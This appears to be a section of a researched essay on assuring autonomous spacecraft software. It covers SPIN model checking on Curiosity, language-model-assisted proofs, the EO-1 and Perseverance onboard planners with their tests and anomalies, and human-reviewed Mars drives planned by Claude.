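In *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification* (2002), Glück and Holzmann applied SPIN to flight software from Deep Space 1. They wanted to reduce the cost of conventional verification, in which engineers devise, run and review many test scenarios. Holzmann later moved from Bell Labs to JPL, which used SPIN extensively on the Curiosity rover that landed on Mars in August 2012.

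Curiosity's software ran 120 tasks in parallel. JPL checked several critical components, including the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at startup, the file system for its flash memory, and the software that manages its data. The data management module was the largest, at about 45,000 lines of C. The team and the module's designer converted it by hand into a SPIN model of about 1,600 lines. In most cases the checks found subtle concurrency errors, which the developers could fix before launch.

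For smaller pieces of code, a program called Modex produced the SPIN model automatically. NASA did not allow the team to publish the rover's code, so the team demonstrated Modex on a published algorithm for a queue that several threads share. The algorithm had appeared with a four-page summary of a proof that it was correct. A few years later, researchers tried to reproduce the proof with a theorem prover and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. They corrected the algorithm and proved the new version, but each proof attempt reportedly took several months. Modex and SPIN found the original error in 12 seconds, nearly all of it spent preparing the model. The error was that if one thread stopped just before it finished adding an item, another thread could remove the same item twice.

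The 12 seconds do not include the work of deciding what to check and writing a short test program to check it. In that program, one thread put ten numbers into the queue, another took them out, and an assertion checked that they came out in the right order. SPIN tried every possible order of steps for that program, whereas the theorem prover's result for the corrected algorithm was not limited to ten numbers or two threads.

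SPIN covered only a small part of Curiosity's software. For the rest, JPL relied on simulation and testing, code reviews, and four static analyzers that ran every night. Between 2008 and 2012, reviewers made about 10,000 comments and the tools produced about 30,000 reports. 84% of these comments and reports led to changes in the code.

Two of JPL's practices would have been useful on the Remote Agent. JPL model-checked the file system again after every change and often caught errors a programmer had just introduced, whereas the Ames group checked the executive only once before the flight. JPL also added a rule to its coding standard only if a tool could check whether programmers had followed it. But Garret's rule against bypassing ESL's protections depended on each programmer knowing about it.

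### Proofs written by language models

A model checker's guarantee covers only the finite model it checks, while a mathematical proof can cover any number of threads and inputs. Until recently, though, such proofs took too much work for most projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

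Language models have changed this quickly. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its developers use a language model to write the hints the verifier needs when it cannot complete a proof alone. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps on its own, though an expert still had to direct the work. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that AI-assisted systems have helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They have also translated modern proofs that won the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and filled gaps automatically.

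Language models make mistakes, but that matters less in proofs than in most of their other work. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof, and the model has to try again if the proof is invalid. Galois concludes from the results in mathematics that AI can now automate the slowest and most difficult parts of formal verification.

Success in mathematics does not show that language models can rule out errors like the Remote Agent's, which depend on the timing of threads. A proof about several threads needs a statement that stays true no matter which thread moves next. For the executive's loop, a suitable one is:

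□(*A is asleep* → *A's note* = *count of event 1*)

This means A never sleeps through a signal. With the critical section in place, the proof is short. A can fall asleep only in the same uninterrupted step in which it finds the two numbers equal, so the statement is true when A's sleep begins. While A is asleep, only B's signal can change the count, and that signal also wakes A. In the version that flew, A could fall asleep after the count had risen, so the first part of the proof would fail, and anyone trying to repair it would have to look at the missing critical section.

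This loop has two threads and a few lines of code. A proof for the whole executive would need many such statements, about the lock table, the database and every thread that used them. The difficulty lies more in how many ways its threads could affect one another than in its length. The subsystem that deadlocked had 10,000 lines, and astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, treats widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for verification with AI tools.

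### What people still have to decide

Tools such as Modex, and now language models, have made producing a model or a proof much less work. A language model could probably also translate the executive's Lisp into Java or PROMELA, which took people weeks in 1997. Someone would still have to make sure that the translation kept the test and the wait as separate steps.

Choosing what to prove still takes judgment. Some requirements, such as the absence of data races, apply to nearly every program, and tools can check them without any information about the program's purpose. The statement about thread A is less obvious. Someone who already suspects a lost signal can write it easily, but a team that doesn't might check only whether the whole program can deadlock. The executive would have passed that check because some of its threads kept running. A team could avoid this problem by requiring a similar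 statement for every wait in a program, since programmers almost never intend a thread to miss the signal it is waiting for. Requirements about what a spacecraft should do are harder to standardize. astrangeattractor calls for more benchmarks for writing specifications as well as proofs, to speed up the automation of both.

Mistakes in simulating a program's surroundings can also hide errors. Lowry explains that a model checker needs a simulated environment that can produce every stimulus the software might meet in operation. In the K9 trial, the organizers supplied a generator meant to produce every possible plan up to a certain size. A bug made it omit some plans, so the model checking team missed an error until someone corrected the generator for the last version. The organizers had also wrongly marked some stretches of code as uninterruptible, which could hide errors in the timing of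 threads.

A proof depends on such assumptions just as much. A proof checker could have accepted a proof about the Remote Agent that assumed every message from the flight software would arrive, and the Remote Agent would still have lost track of the ion engine on May 21.

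## How have later missions assured planners that run on board?

The Remote Agent ran in space for less than two days in total. NASA has since used onboard planners for years at a time on two spacecraft, the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1) and the Mars rover Perseverance. The engineers' accounts of both missions describe reviews, tests and layers of protection, but no proof that the planner can produce only safe plans.

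### Earth Observing One

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 under the same New Millennium program as Deep Space 1 and designed it to last a year. According to Via Satellite (2017), NASA decommissioned it on March 30, 2017. For most of that time, JPL software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment planned its observations. The software could, for example, detect fresh lava in an image of a volcano and schedule another image on a later orbit. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* credits the software with more than 67,000 images and about 3 million commands between 2004 and 2017.

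The planner, CASPER, repaired an existing plan instead of building a new one from scratch each time. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how it compared the plan with the latest state of the satellite and listed the conflicts, such as an image that needed more storage than was free. It changed the plan to resolve one conflict at a time, checking again after each change, until none remained.

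CASPER could schedule images, downlinks and turns of the satellite. Engineers on the ground still calculated when each target would come into view, and they managed the momentum of the wheels that turn the satellite. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* adds that CASPER's domain model included only a few resources, because the processor was too slow for a long search.

A second program, SCL, expanded each planned activity into commands and checked them before sending them to the flight software, which could also reject them. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, show how the layers dealt with one hazard. A camera called Hyperion could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes:

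| Layer | Protection against overheating |
|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a command to switch the camera off follows each command to switch it on, within the time limit |
| CASPER | Plans the two commands as a pair, no further apart than the limit |
| SCL | Times the camera and switches it off if it stays on too long |
| Flight software | Shuts the camera down if it is still on |

Specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems listed the hazards, and the team added every safeguard it could build with reasonable effort. As on Deep Space 1, operators could cut off the software's commands at a single point. The software ran on the data recorder's processor, so it could not take processing time or memory from the main computer.

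Several layers of checks help less if they all contain the same mistake. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which kept the two consistent but would also have copied any error in the model. Cichy and colleagues print a possible example. They write that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but CASPER's rule requires the value "closed", and so does the check generated from it. This may be a slip in the paper or a confusing name for the value, but if the rule was wrong, the generated check could not have revealed it.

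For a more independent check in its tests, the team wrote a safety monitor without using either program's model. The monitor read only the final commands and tracked them with state machines that represented the safety constraints. The Remote Agent's plan checker, by contrast, took most of its queries from the planner's own rules.

### Six simulated years of testing

Cichy and colleagues based their tests on those of the Remote Agent's planner, starting from a normal scenario and varying its parameters. JPL counts 38 parameters, which would allow 2<sup>38</sup> combinations (about 270 billion) even if each had only two values. The testers drew many of the values at random from a bell curve centered on the normal value, so that about 5% fell outside the acceptable range. They also changed the satellite's simulated state during tests.

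Cichy and colleagues simulated more than six years of operations in six months. They ran most of the tests on workstations, which they considered useful for checking the domain models but not the timing of the code. Before a new version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on simple single-board computers and a week on the flight testbeds.

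The requirement was therefore weakest on the machines that best reproduced the timing in flight. By the calculation used for the Remote Agent's ground tests, one week without failures is compatible with a true rate of up to three failures a week, so it could not have ruled out a rare timing error.

The team concentrated on the domain models because CASPER and SCL were already mature, well-tested programs. The Remote Agent's team had made the same argument about its own engines, and one of those engines later deadlocked in flight.

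### What went wrong on Earth Observing One

By July 2005, the satellite had had about 25 anomalies, and JPL reports that four of them caused the loss of images. Errors in the domain models were the most common cause. Tran and colleagues describe four of the anomalies in detail, two of which came from such errors.

In July 2004, SCL did not start a downlink because the voltage and current of the satellite's transceiver were outside the required range. The model required them to be in range before the transceiver was on, when the readings could not yet be valid. Testing had missed the error because the testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always supplied the readings for "on". Operators started the downlink by hand. Another rule had preserved the stored images by preventing SCL from erasing them before a successful downlink.

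In January 2005, operators switched the transceiver on for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to be switched on only when it was off. The next scheduled contact began by switching it on, which now conflicted with its state, so CASPER removed that contact from the plan. The operators switched the transceiver off again hours before the contact was due, but CASPER did not restore the contact.

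The team fixed both problems by deleting the rule. Model checking might have caught the January error if the model had let operators switch the transceiver at any time. It would probably have missed the July error, because engineers who believed the readings were always valid would have built that assumption into the model.

The other two anomalies, like the lost engine confirmation on Deep Space 1, involved wrong information about healthy equipment. In April 2004, a bug in the flight software's handling of time led SCL to treat a successful image-processing step as a failure. SCL then blocked the next step, which CASPER had already committed to. In February 2005, a burst of activity on the processor kept SCL from registering that a camera cover had closed, so it sent the command again, which did no harm. Tran and colleagues suggest comparing several readings before concluding that a command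 has failed.

The layers also had gaps. Sensor data did not always reach SCL quickly enough for time-critical commands, so the team left out several checks on those commands. JPL acknowledges that SCL could then no longer ensure they were safe. From 2004, the satellite also carried Livingstone 2, a later version of the Remote Agent's diagnosis program. Its domain model covered the satellite but not CASPER or SCL, so it could not have diagnosed a deadlock in the planning software either.

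### Perseverance's simpler planner

Operators on Earth cannot predict exactly how long a rover's activities will take or how much heating its motors and instruments will need. They used to leave generous margins, so the rover was often awake with nothing to do, which drained its battery. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes the software JPL developed to recover this time and energy.

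The planner chooses when activities start, when the rover sleeps and when its heaters run. If there is time and energy to spare, it can add activities that operators have marked optional. People still write the command sequence for each activity, and the planner only starts it. The planner also has no control over communication windows, so it cannot cancel a contact with Earth as CASPER did.

It takes one activity at a time, works out which start times would satisfy the constraints, and picks one. It never backtracks, so it can miss a schedule that exists. Suppose a one-hour imaging task can start at 10:00 or 11:00, while a one-hour drive can start only at 10:00. If the planner puts the imaging at 10:00, the drive no longer fits. The Remote Agent's planner would have gone back and moved the imaging to 11:00.

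In return, planning is fast and its duration is predictable. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give a formula for the amount of computation with *n* activities and *p* periods of preheating. Its largest power of *n* appears in a term that simplifies to:

[8 + 128(1 + *p*)<sup>3</sup>] *n*<sup>3</sup>

If *p* stays the same, doubling the number of activities makes this term eight times as large, whereas the work in a backtracking search can grow exponentially. Reich and Chien also report a proof that the planner always finishes, which shows that every part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work. To make the proof possible, the team replaced a numerical search for heating times with a table.

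A planning run took six seconds on average in the first year of use. The Remote Agent needed 50 to 90 minutes for each plan, on a processor with about a sixth of the clock speed. The proof rules out endless searches, an improvement over the Remote Agent's planner, but it does not show that the schedules are safe or that the planner's concurrent tasks work together correctly.

The second limitation matters because the planner runs as two tasks that share the processor with almost 90 others. One produces schedules, and the other carries them out by starting and stopping activities. They could in principle deadlock. However, the task that carries out the schedule runs about once a second, and the planner revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake and after unexpected events. This repetition probably makes a single lost signal less serious than it was in the Remote Agent's executive.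 Gaines attributes the design to the need to respond quickly without using too much processor time, and does not mention lost signals.

Reich and Chien list "formal methods" among the team's practices, but the term covers less here than in the Ames group's work. Under it they list a static analyzer and two tools that check mainly for memory errors while the program runs. They do not list model checking, although JPL had used SPIN on critical parts of Curiosity's software.

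### Testing on Earth and then on Mars

Perseverance had been working on Mars for about 500 sols (Martian days) under the old method before the main tests of the planner. The team converted real plans from this period into test scenarios and dropped a separate campaign of randomized tests, which it considered superseded. Using real plans made the tests realistic but tied them to conditions the rover had already met.

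Reich and Chien argue that the scenario-based approach used for EO-1 was not enough for a more complex vehicle in a less predictable environment. The team completed 182 test cases, mostly on workstations with simulated hardware, and filed 59 problem reports. Most of the tests examined one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up.

Engineers can also rerun the scheduling code on Earth from the exact conditions recorded on Mars, which helps them explain a surprising schedule. On Deep Space 1, the ground copy of the planner worked from slightly different inputs.

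JPL then increased the planner's authority in stages, as Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, explains:

| Date | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | About 30 minutes of dummy activities; then sleep and heating, still with dummy activities; then a full sol of real work |
| From October 5, 2023 | Routine operations, with flexible start times but a fixed order of activities |
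| Later | Reordering of activities, longer drives and optional activities |

According to JPL, the last features the project wanted were in use by May 2024. Some others will stay switched off because their benefits did not justify the cost of testing them and preparing operators. Deep Space 1 had also planned to start with a short, simple run, but dropped it for lack of time.

The protections that guard the rover against human errors also apply to the planner's activities. They include checks for conflicting activities, monitors for power and temperature, and software that monitors the health of the other flight software. The team added monitors for battery charge and errors in plans. If the health monitoring detects tasks that have stopped responding, it catches a kind of failure that Deep Space 1's onboard protections missed.

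### The planner's record on Mars

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols by September 25, 2025. No anomaly had forced the mission back to its old method. The planner had also saved enough time and energy to be useful. In a sample of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 meters of extra driving in its first year.

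Published anomaly counts differ because they cover different things. Gaines reports five involving flaws in the planner's software, two of which resulted in a lost activity. Reich and Chien count six for the planner. Waldram counts 25 across everything that was new about operations with the planner, on the ground as well as on Mars.

Six of Waldram's 25 concerned failed activities. He attributes three and a half of these to heating, one and a half to the planner's software and one to a process on the ground, presumably because one failure had two causes. The heating data came from new scripts that still needed manual review, which left room for human error. As on EO-1, much of the trouble came from the information given to the planner rather than from how it planned.

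This record is far stronger evidence of reliability than the Remote Agent's two runs. If the sols were independent and the software had not changed, 656 sols without a failure serious enough to stop the planner's use would put the risk of such a failure below about 1 in 220 per sol, at 95% confidence. But the team fixed errors and added features during this period, and the figure does not cover less serious failures.

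### Drives planned by a language model

In December 2025, Perseverance followed two routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. Human planners normally choose the waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude chose them for these drives, using orbital images and slope data. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. The rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

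Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude assembled the route from ten-meter segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. Engineers had first given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. That number indicates how detailed the simulation was but doesn't show how many situations it covered. Engineers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude had not received showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

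JPL's announcement describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". This may be true of Claude's original route, but according to Anthropic, people corrected it before it was sent to Mars. They used information that the model lacked and that a second look at the same orbital images might not have provided.

The rover's navigation software still compared possible paths and chose one during the drives, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows.

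Checking a plan on the ground is easier than assuring an onboard planner. The engineers only had to decide whether two particular routes were safe, and they didn't need to know how the model had found them. The onboard planner typically makes about 16 schedules per sol, and the rover acts on them before anyone on Earth has seen them, so engineers need to be confident beforehand in every schedule it might produce. This favors a simple algorithm on board, while a language model can be useful on the ground even if no one can predict its output.

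Checking routes on the ground takes time, and if conditions change after the engineers have approved a route, they cannot revise it until they next communicate with the rover. Because people corrected Claude's work, the two successful drives are little evidence of how safe its routes would be without review.

### What the later teams relied on

The four systems differ most in how much they leave to the software:

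| System | What the software chooses | Main checks beforehand | What limits the harm from an error | Problems in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Activities and detailed commands to meet broad goals | Tests, a plan checker, model checking of part of the executive | Flight software and ground control could shut it off | A deadlock and a lost message in two runs |
| EO-1 | Images, downlinks and turns | Model reviews, randomized tests, an independent safety monitor | Checks by SCL and the flight software; a separate processor | About 25 anomalies by July 2005, four with lost images |
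| Perseverance's planner | Timing, sleep, heating and optional activities | Tests of each capability, code analyzers, a proof that planning ends | The rover's usual protections; no control over communication windows | Six reports of failed activities by early 2025 |
| AI-planned drives | Waypoints | Simulation and human review of each route | Human approval; the rover's own navigation | None reported in two drives |

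The EO-1 and Perseverance teams relied mainly on restricting their planners and containing errors. EO-1's team also added independent checks, and Perseverance's team proved one property of its algorithm. Restriction can prevent whole classes of error, such as endless searches or canceled contacts, while containment only limits the damage, as it had on Deep Space 1. In the anomalies described for the two later missions, they lost images, activities or a contact, but neither lost its spacecraft.

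The reported anomalies suggest that checking concurrent code would have addressed only a small part of the problems, since wrong models and inputs caused more of them. These results do not show that model checking was unnecessary, however, because no team ran the same planner with and without it. A rare timing error could remain in either system, as one did in the Remote Agent.

The later teams knew about the Remote Agent, but their accounts do not give the deadlock as a reason for their choices. Cichy and colleagues cite the tests of its planner as a precedent, and Tran and colleagues list the experiment as related work. Reich and Chien include it in a table of earlier onboard planners and give its duration as 48 hours, the planned length of the scenario that the deadlock cut short.
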